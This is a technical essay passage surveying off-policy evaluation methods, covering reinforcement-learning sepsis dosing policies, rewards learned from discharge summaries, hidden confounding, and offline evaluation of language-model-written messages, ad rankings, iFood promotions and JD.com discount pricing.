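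The difference in overdosing comes to about four decisions out of more than 8,000, if stays in the test set had about twelve steps, as in the full dataset. The underdosing rule also overlaps with a guideline the team used in training, which calls for vasopressors when blood pressure stays low after fluids. These checks show that SepsisAgent avoids some obvious mistakes, but a policy can pass them and still choose the wrong dose for most patients.

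### Rewards from discharge summaries

Survival as a measure doesn't distinguish a patient who goes home well from one who needs dialysis for life. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a fuller reward from the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model helps define the reward, and a conventional numerical policy chooses the doses.

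GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, read each summary and scored the stay from 1, for a sudden death that might have been avoidable, to 5, for survival with a good recovery. It also rated how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment. On 150 summaries, its scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (weighted kappas of 0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

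The team then paired higher-scoring stays with lower-scoring ones and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model. The reward for a stay $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards for its steps:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t).$$

Pairs counted for more when their scores were further apart and their summaries were more relevant. A larger gap in scores also required a wider margin in reward.

The learned reward correlated more strongly than a mortality-only reward with days free of organ support (0.48 against 0.38), but less strongly with mortality itself. The correlations almost disappeared when the team shuffled the scores among patients, which shows that the summaries contain information about how patients fared.

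But a preference between two stays doesn't show which dose made the difference. The reward model could fit most preferences by giving low rewards to states in which patients are very ill, while learning little about treatment. As with SepsisAgent's world model, the correlations don't test whether the reward model can rank doses for the same patient.

Tan and colleagues measured how far each policy's recommendations were from the doses that doctors gave, and used regression to test whether patients did worse when the distance was greater. They decided against off-policy evaluation because each policy had a different reward, so the estimated values would not be comparable. They could have used it to estimate survival for all the policies, although poor overlap would still have been a problem.

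Each standard deviation of extra distance between a patient's treatment and the new policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week and about 60 per cent higher odds of death. The association with death was about as strong for a policy trained on mortality alone, but the association with organ support was weaker for the other rewards. The policies ranked in the same order among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, but the effects were smaller.

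This method can favour a useless policy. Suppose the dose makes no difference to a patient's risk of death. Half of patients remain stable, receive dose level 1 and have a 5 per cent risk, while the other half deteriorate, receive level 3 and have a 25 per cent risk. A policy that always recommends no treatment differs from the doctors' choices by one level for stable patients and three levels for the others. Patients whose doctors came closest to following the policy will die less often, but only because they were the stable ones.

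The regression adjusts for how ill patients are at the start, but not for whether they get worse later. Tan and colleagues' policy recommends minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so this missing adjustment could account for some of its results. Their random control policy showed only weak or inconsistent associations, but a policy that always recommends the lowest dose would have been a more demanding comparison.

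### What doctors saw and the records lack

Every estimator in this section assumes that, among patients with the same recorded state, the choice of dose was unrelated to anything else that affected survival. When that assumption fails, hidden confounding can bias the estimates. For example, a doctor may give a higher dose after noticing cold, mottled skin or hearing from a nurse that a patient is getting worse, but the database contains only the dose.

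Suppose half the patients with the same recorded state are sicker than the other half, but the records don't show it. Doctors recognise the sicker patients and give 80 per cent of them a high dose, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The true survival rates are as follows.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in worse condition | 70% | 60% |
| Other patients | 95% | 95% |
| If everyone received this dose | 82.5% | 77.5% |
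| Among those who did receive it, as recorded | 75% | 88% |

Giving everyone the high dose would save five more patients in every hundred than giving everyone the low dose. In the records, the high dose appears to cause thirteen more deaths in every hundred patients than the low dose, because most of the patients who received it were already sicker.

Importance sampling, FQE and the doubly robust estimator would all give the answers in the last row. Doctors chose each dose half the time in this recorded state, so overlap is excellent, and a larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise. The bias can also run the other way and make low doses look deadly, because patients may receive little treatment after they and their doctors have decided to stop aggressive care. Agreement between estimators doesn't rule out either problem.

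The doctors' probabilities are another weak point, because analysts have to estimate them with a model. If the model estimates a 5 per cent probability for a dose that doctors chose 8 per cent of the time, the weight is 1.6 times too large. These errors multiply, so ten of them in one stay make the stay's weight about 110 times too large.

Coarse categories also hide differences in treatment. In Pei and colleagues' data, the highest level for each drug covers every dose in the top quarter of those given. The sickest patients probably receive the largest doses within that level, so its recorded results may be a poor guide to the effect of a more moderate dose in the same level. The four-hour steps have a similar effect. If a patient's blood pressure falls in the second hour and a doctor starts a vasopressor in the third, the recorded state describes her before the fall. The doctor then appears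 to have given the drug to a stable patient who went on to do badly.

As a next step, Tan and colleagues suggest silent deployment, in which a policy makes recommendations during real care but nobody acts on them. If doctors also noted why they disagreed with a recommendation, their reasons could reveal which signs are missing from the data. Finding out whether the policy saves lives would still require a randomised trial. The trial could begin with choices between doses that doctors already use regularly for similar patients, where the risk is lowest and estimates from old records depend least on extrapolation.

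## Promotions and messages judged before a live test

The sepsis policies chose among only 25 dose combinations, and one policy's estimated gain still depended mainly on two patients. A policy that writes messages chooses among vastly more possible texts. Companies nevertheless want to judge such policies in advance, because live tests are slow and use up traffic. Meta's test of AdLlama, for example, took ten weeks and nearly 35,000 advertisers to detect a change in clicks.

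### Almost every message is new

Off-policy evaluation needs records of the actions the new policy would take. If a language model at the news app writes each alert from scratch and gives each token a probability of about one half, a particular 20-token alert has a probability of about one in a million. A log of 100,000 alerts will therefore contain very few of the texts a new model would write, and hardly any that went to a similar reader.

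If both models could write a text, its importance weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, just as the weight of a sepsis record was the product of the ratios at each step. If the new model makes each of the alert's 20 tokens 1.5 times as likely as the old model did, the alert's weight is $1.5^{20}\approx3{,}300$.

More randomness in the old system may not help. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such randomness is often local. The system rewords its messages but seldom tries a different approach, so the log may hold a thousand versions of the bare headline and nothing else.

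A reward model can score any text, but for nearly all new ones it has to extrapolate.

### Choosing a strategy instead of a wording

PolicyLift, a three-stage method from Schweisthal and colleagues, estimates the value of a general strategy, for which the log may contain thousands of examples.

First, a neural network sorts every logged message into one of a few codes (eight in the experiments). Training minimises

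$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda_1\sum_c D(P,Q_c)+\lambda_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

The first term favours codes that help predict the outcome. In the second, $P$ is the mix of situations in the whole log, $Q_c$ is the mix among messages with code $c$, and $D$ measures the distance between them. If the old system used a code only for sports fans, a model of that code's results would have to extrapolate to everyone else. The last term compares how often each code occurs, $\hat p$, with an even split, so that no code becomes rare.

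Next, PolicyLift predicts the outcome of each code in each situation and picks the code with the best predicted outcome. It considers only codes that the old system would use often enough in that situation (at least 3 per cent of the time in the experiments). Finally, it draws messages from the old system until one has the chosen code, and sends that message.

The last stage may seem wasteful, since a language model could simply write a message in the chosen style. But the estimated value of a code is an average over the messages that the old system wrote under it, and a new writer may produce better or worse ones. Let $\mu$ be the old system and $\kappa$ whatever writes the new messages, and let $g_\mu(x,c)$ and $g_\kappa(x,c)$ be the average outcomes of their messages with code $c$ in situation $x$. Write $\pi_C$ for the policy over codes and $V_C$ for its true value when the old system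 supplies the messages. The value after launch is then

$$V=V_C+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_c\pi_C(c\mid x)\,\big(g_\kappa(x,c)-g_\mu(x,c)\big)\Big].$$

Schweisthal and colleagues call the second part of $V$ the deployment gap. Suppose one code at the news app covers headlines with a line of context. Useful context is worth 2.2 and irrelevant context 1.2, and the old system writes useful context 80 per cent of the time, so the code's value is 2.0. With a new writer that produces useful context only 30 per cent of the time, the value would be 1.5, a gap of −0.5. If the new writer produces texts that the old system never would, we can't estimate the gap from the log, because the log would be the same whatever those texts were worth.

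If the operator draws messages from the old system until one matches the code, $\kappa$ equals $\mu$, so the gap is zero and any true improvement at the level of codes carries over to the messages. Like the estimators for sepsis, the proof assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of message and the outcome. It is also about the true value of each code, which the operator can only estimate.

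In a simulation where messages under the same code differed greatly, Schweisthal and colleagues compared four ways of producing messages, each with the same ideal policy for choosing codes. Drawing messages from the old system raised the average outcome by 0.62. A learned generator lowered it by 2.17, and two simpler methods lowered it by 2.01 and 2.19.

### What PolicyLift costs and gains

If the old system produces the chosen code with probability $p$, the search takes $1/p$ draws on average, or at most about 33 with a 3 per cent threshold. In a test with film descriptions, the team stopped after 20 draws and, if none produced the code, sent an ordinary message from the old system. With $p=0.03$, the search would fail $0.97^{20}\approx54$ per cent of the time, which is harmless but loses more than half of the expected gain. The failure rate would fall to 12 per cent with $p=0.1$.

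The same threshold limits overoptimisation. PolicyLift can make a message at most about 33 times as likely as before, so its KL divergence from the old system is at most $\log 33.3\approx3.5$, provided the estimated code probabilities are accurate. The outcome model compares only eight codes, so there are few chances for a large scoring error to determine the choice, whereas best-of-n searches for the single highest-scoring text. If the alarmist alert C had its own code, the threshold would exclude it, because the editors send it only 1 per cent of the time. But PolicyLift would choose C if the old system sent it often and the operator measured success by openings. PolicyLift also needs an old system that can supply dozens of drafts for each reader, which human editors could not do.

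Mistral-7B, an open language model, generated the film descriptions, and a simulator trained on real users' ratings supplied the rewards. With 10,000 logged examples per run, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. Two methods that also used data on which prompt had produced each text reached 0.227 and 0.268, although the second method's results varied widely between runs.

A test with generated headlines for real articles was less convincing. The full method improved the simulated reward by 0.048, but assigning codes at random improved it by 0.040. Codes unrelated to the outcome should not improve the reward, so most of the gain may not have come from learning useful strategies.

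Poor overlap remains a problem at the level of codes. In another simulation, the old system chose one strategy about 91 per cent of the time. The learned policy improved the average outcome by 0.030, but the estimate of its value was off by 0.049 on average. An operator with only that estimate could not have told whether the policy was an improvement. Schweisthal and colleagues did not run a live test but suggest A/B tests as a next step.

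### Reusing human rankings

An operator can also avoid unseen text by fixing the list of possible answers in advance, as Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) do in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*. An old policy picks and ranks a few answers from the list, and people rerank them. A policy's value is the probability that the answer it ranks first is the one people prefer.

A ranking contains information about every answer shown, including those that the old policy put last. Bhargava and colleagues assume that people's preferences depend on which answers they see, not on the order of presentation. Their best-performing weights therefore compare how likely each policy is to show a given set of answers, regardless of order. Seven answers have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set, so if people rank all seven, every policy has a weight of 1 and can be evaluated from the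 log. If people see only two of the seven, there are 21 possible sets, and a policy that favours sets the old policy rarely showed again gets large weights.

The team tested this on 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt. The old policy was Phi3, a small Microsoft model, and the new policies were blends of Phi3 and Meta's Llama3. Weighting by sets was the most accurate method when each ranking covered more than two answers, and ordinary importance sampling was always the least accurate. With two answers, a reward model did well, largely because the best two were usually so close that a guess of 50 per cent was nearly right.

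The team calculated the probability that Phi3 and Llama3 each assign to the seven existing answers, then rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to one. Neither model wrote any of the answers, so the results show how well Llama3 would choose from the list, not how people would judge its own writing. A company with seven approved notifications could use this method, but if its model wrote a new one each time, people would still need to rank the new texts.

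### Evaluating ads without logged probabilities

Meta's advertising system chooses among existing ads, so unseen wording is less of a problem. But auctions, filters and business rules act after the ranking model, and nobody logs the probability that a user will see a particular ad. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates new ranking models by replay. Each new model chooses ads for past users, a reward model predicts the clicks, and the average prediction is the new model's estimated value.

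The reward model learns from ads that the old system showed, which may differ from those the candidates would choose. To correct for this, Malmir and colleagues train a classifier to predict which policy paired a given user and ad. If $q_0$ is the classifier's probability for the old system and $q_j$ its probability for candidate $j$, then $q_j/q_0$ estimates how many times as often the candidate makes that pairing as the old system does. They train one reward model for all the candidates, weighting each logged pairing by the average of its ratios and capping very large weights. For example, if the classifier gives probabilities of 0.1 for the old system, 0.3 for the first of two candidates and 0.6 for the second, the ratios are 3 and 6, and the pairing's weight is 4.5.

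They also prove a limit on the error. With rewards between 0 and 1, the following holds for all candidates at once with high probability:

$$|\hat V_j-V_j|\;\le\;E_j+C_j+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

$E_j$ is the reward model's error on pairings with reasonable support in the log, averaged over candidate $j$'s choices. $C_j$ is the "cold-start" share, the proportion of the candidate's choices that the old system would rarely or never make. The bound allows the reward model's prediction to be completely wrong for each cold-start choice. The last term limits the chance error from replaying $N$ candidates on $m$ past situations, and $\delta$ is the probability that the error exceeds this limit. For five candidates, 20,000 situations and $\delta=0.05$, this term is about 0.012.

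More data and a better reward model shrink $E_j$, and a longer replay shrinks the last term. None of these affects $C_j$, because the old system keeps making the same choices, and only showing users different ads would fill that gap in the data.

The estimates may overrate the candidate they rank first and underrate the one that is actually best. If other errors have become negligible, the loss from choosing the top-ranked candidate is therefore at most about twice the largest cold-start share. The operator sets the largest acceptable loss, trusts the offline choice if this bound is below that, and otherwise runs a live test of the candidates.

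Malmir and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with up to six candidates per trial. The table shows how often each estimator picked the best candidate. The "doubly robust" estimator adds the correction based on logged outcomes.

| Estimator | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67% | 87% | 96% |
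| Reweighted reward model | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| Ordinary, doubly robust | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| Reweighted, doubly robust | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Average cold-start share | 43% | 25% | 12% |

Reweighting helped most where overlap was poor, but the live-test rule would have been extremely conservative here. Even a cold-start share of 12 per cent allows for a loss of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the reweighted reward model's actual average loss was 0.0014 or less. An operator with any sensible limit would have sent every group of candidates to a live test, including those where the offline choice was nearly always right.

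The team then used production data from five candidates that had served live traffic, so their real click rates were known. The reweighted reward model picked the best candidate in 20 of 50 random subsamples (40 per cent), and the ordinary reward model did so in 18 (36 per cent). The doubly robust version of the reweighted model did best, at 44 per cent. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

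Importance sampling estimated the click rates more accurately than the reweighted reward model, with an average error of 4 per cent compared with 12 per cent, but it picked the best candidate only 24 per cent of the time. Even a small error can change the candidates' order if it doesn't affect them all equally. The reweighted model's top two candidates differed by only 0.15 per cent on average and swapped places in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should go to a live test.

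The problem is worse for models that write new ads. A good classifier could probably tell their texts from the old ones almost every time, which would make nearly every choice a cold start. The team could lower the measured cold-start share by giving the classifier a coarser description of each text, such as its topic and tone, but the estimates would then be reliable only if the omitted details did not affect clicks.

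### Offline rankings and a live promotion test

Promotions are easier to evaluate because a company usually offers only a few discounts. *LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that predicts how customers of iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery company, will respond to each discount. The 4-billion-parameter model reads the day, the delivery shift, a summary of the customer's history and a lettered list of discounts. It gives a probability to each letter and to "no purchase".

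The team treats each letter as the smallest discount that would lead the customer to order. If $q_j$ is the probability of discount $j$, in order of size from no discount upwards, the predicted chance of an order at discount $k$ is

$$r_k=\sum_{j=0}^{k}q_j.$$

For example, if the probabilities are 5 per cent for no discount, 4 per cent for 10 per cent off and 3 per cent for 20 per cent off, the predicted order rates are the running totals, 5, 9 and 12 per cent, so a larger discount can never lower the prediction.

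The logs record the discount at which a customer ordered, but not the smallest discount that would have worked. Midavaine and colleagues use the recorded discount as a proxy for the smallest one, since customers may see several offers in a month but typically order at most once. This proxy can greatly overstate a discount's effect. Suppose the old system offers 20 per cent off to 100 customers and ten order, eight of whom would have ordered anyway. All ten get the label "20 per cent", so the model learns that the discount adds ten orders when it adds two.

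Before the live test, the team compared LCM-Promo with a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees. Using data from a randomised trial, both ranked customers by how much one fixed promotion would change their behaviour. LCM-Promo did about as well as the forest on AUUC and Qini, which measure the whole ranking, but worse on Uplift@30, which measures only the top 30 per cent. The forest had an advantage because it had trained on earlier randomised trials, whereas LCM-Promo had trained on ordinary logs.

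These measures would not reveal the labelling problem if it inflated every customer's predicted response equally. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) notes that Qini and AUUC assess how well a model orders people, but do not directly capture the value of a policy in use. Suppose a discount pays for itself only if it raises the chance of an order by at least 5 points. One model predicts increases of 8, 4 and 1 points for three groups, and another predicts 18, 14 and 11. Both rank the groups in the same order and get the same ranking score, but the first would give the discount only to the first group, while the second would give it to everyone. Alves and colleagues recommend using offline evaluation to screen candidates, but not as a guarantee of how they will rank in live use.

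iFood then ran a one-month live test on lapsed customers. A random 10 per cent got promotions based on LCM-Promo, and the rest got those of the earlier system, which forecast orders for each customer segment from a moving average. Both groups had the same budget constraint and the same method of allocating promotions. LCM-Promo increased the order rate by 1 per cent and cut promotion costs by 6 per cent, which works out at about 7 per cent less spending per order if the figures cover the same customers. The paper gives no margins of error.

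The random forest was not in the live test, so the live result doesn't contradict the offline one, and nobody knows whether the forest would have done even better. LCM-Promo also let iFood replace about 50 customer segments with more than 1,000 clusters, so finer targeting may explain much of the gain. iFood has since extended the system to all lapsed customers.

### A pricing policy with mixed offline results

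The evidence from JD.com's discount-pricing system also differs between the two stages. In *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (2026), Feng, Deng and colleagues use a small, frozen language model to turn product titles into numerical features. A second network predicts each product's next-day sales value with and without a discount, and the system ranks products by the difference.

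Product text can reveal a decision the company has already made. If staff add "clearance" to a title after discounting a product, the network may use the word as a shortcut. This shortcut fails when nobody has set the price yet. Feng and colleagues therefore penalise the network when its internal features predict whether a product had a discount.

They compared versions with and without this penalty on data from a randomised pricing trial. Their main measure was how far the discount's effect among the top 30 per cent of products exceeded its average effect. The penalty raised this from 0.106 to 0.258 on average over five runs. But in one run the penalty lowered it sharply, and the average improvement was only about 0.7 standard errors. The estimated value of the resulting pricing policy was slightly lower with the penalty (7.10) than without it (7.15).

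In a separate one-week live test, the complete pricing policy increased the number of items sold by 5.45 per cent and total sales value by 1.91 per cent. Feng and colleagues report no margins of error. The control group did not use the same policy without the penalty, so the test doesn't isolate the penalty's effect or resolve the offline comparison. Live tests of language-model systems commonly fail to separate the effects of different components. Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, notes that companies often credit message text with gains that partly come from better targeting or timing.

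### Profit and later purchases

Profit can also fall when sales rise. JD.com's figures imply that average revenue per item fell by about 3.4 per cent. If the mix of products stayed the same and each item cost the company 90 per cent of its old price, profit would have fallen by about 30 per cent. Profit would have risen only if items cost the company less than about 35 per cent of their old price. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not establish higher profit or long-term performance.

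A week is also too short to separate new demand from purchases that shoppers would have made later. Someone who buys two months' worth of detergent during a discount raises sales in the test week and lowers them the following month. If the company assigned products instead of shoppers to the two policies, discounted items could have taken sales from similar items in the control group, which would exaggerate the difference.

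iFood's month-long test has a similar gap. An order from a lapsed customer is valuable if the customer starts ordering regularly again, but much less so if it is the only one. Customers may even learn that staying away for a while earns them a discount. Data from before the launch can't show that response, because the new policy would be what taught it to them.

iFood could measure the lasting value by keeping a random group of customers on the old system for a year and comparing their total spending, after promotion and delivery costs, with that of customers on the new one. The groups would need to include active customers as well as lapsed ones, since an active customer might stop ordering to get an offer.
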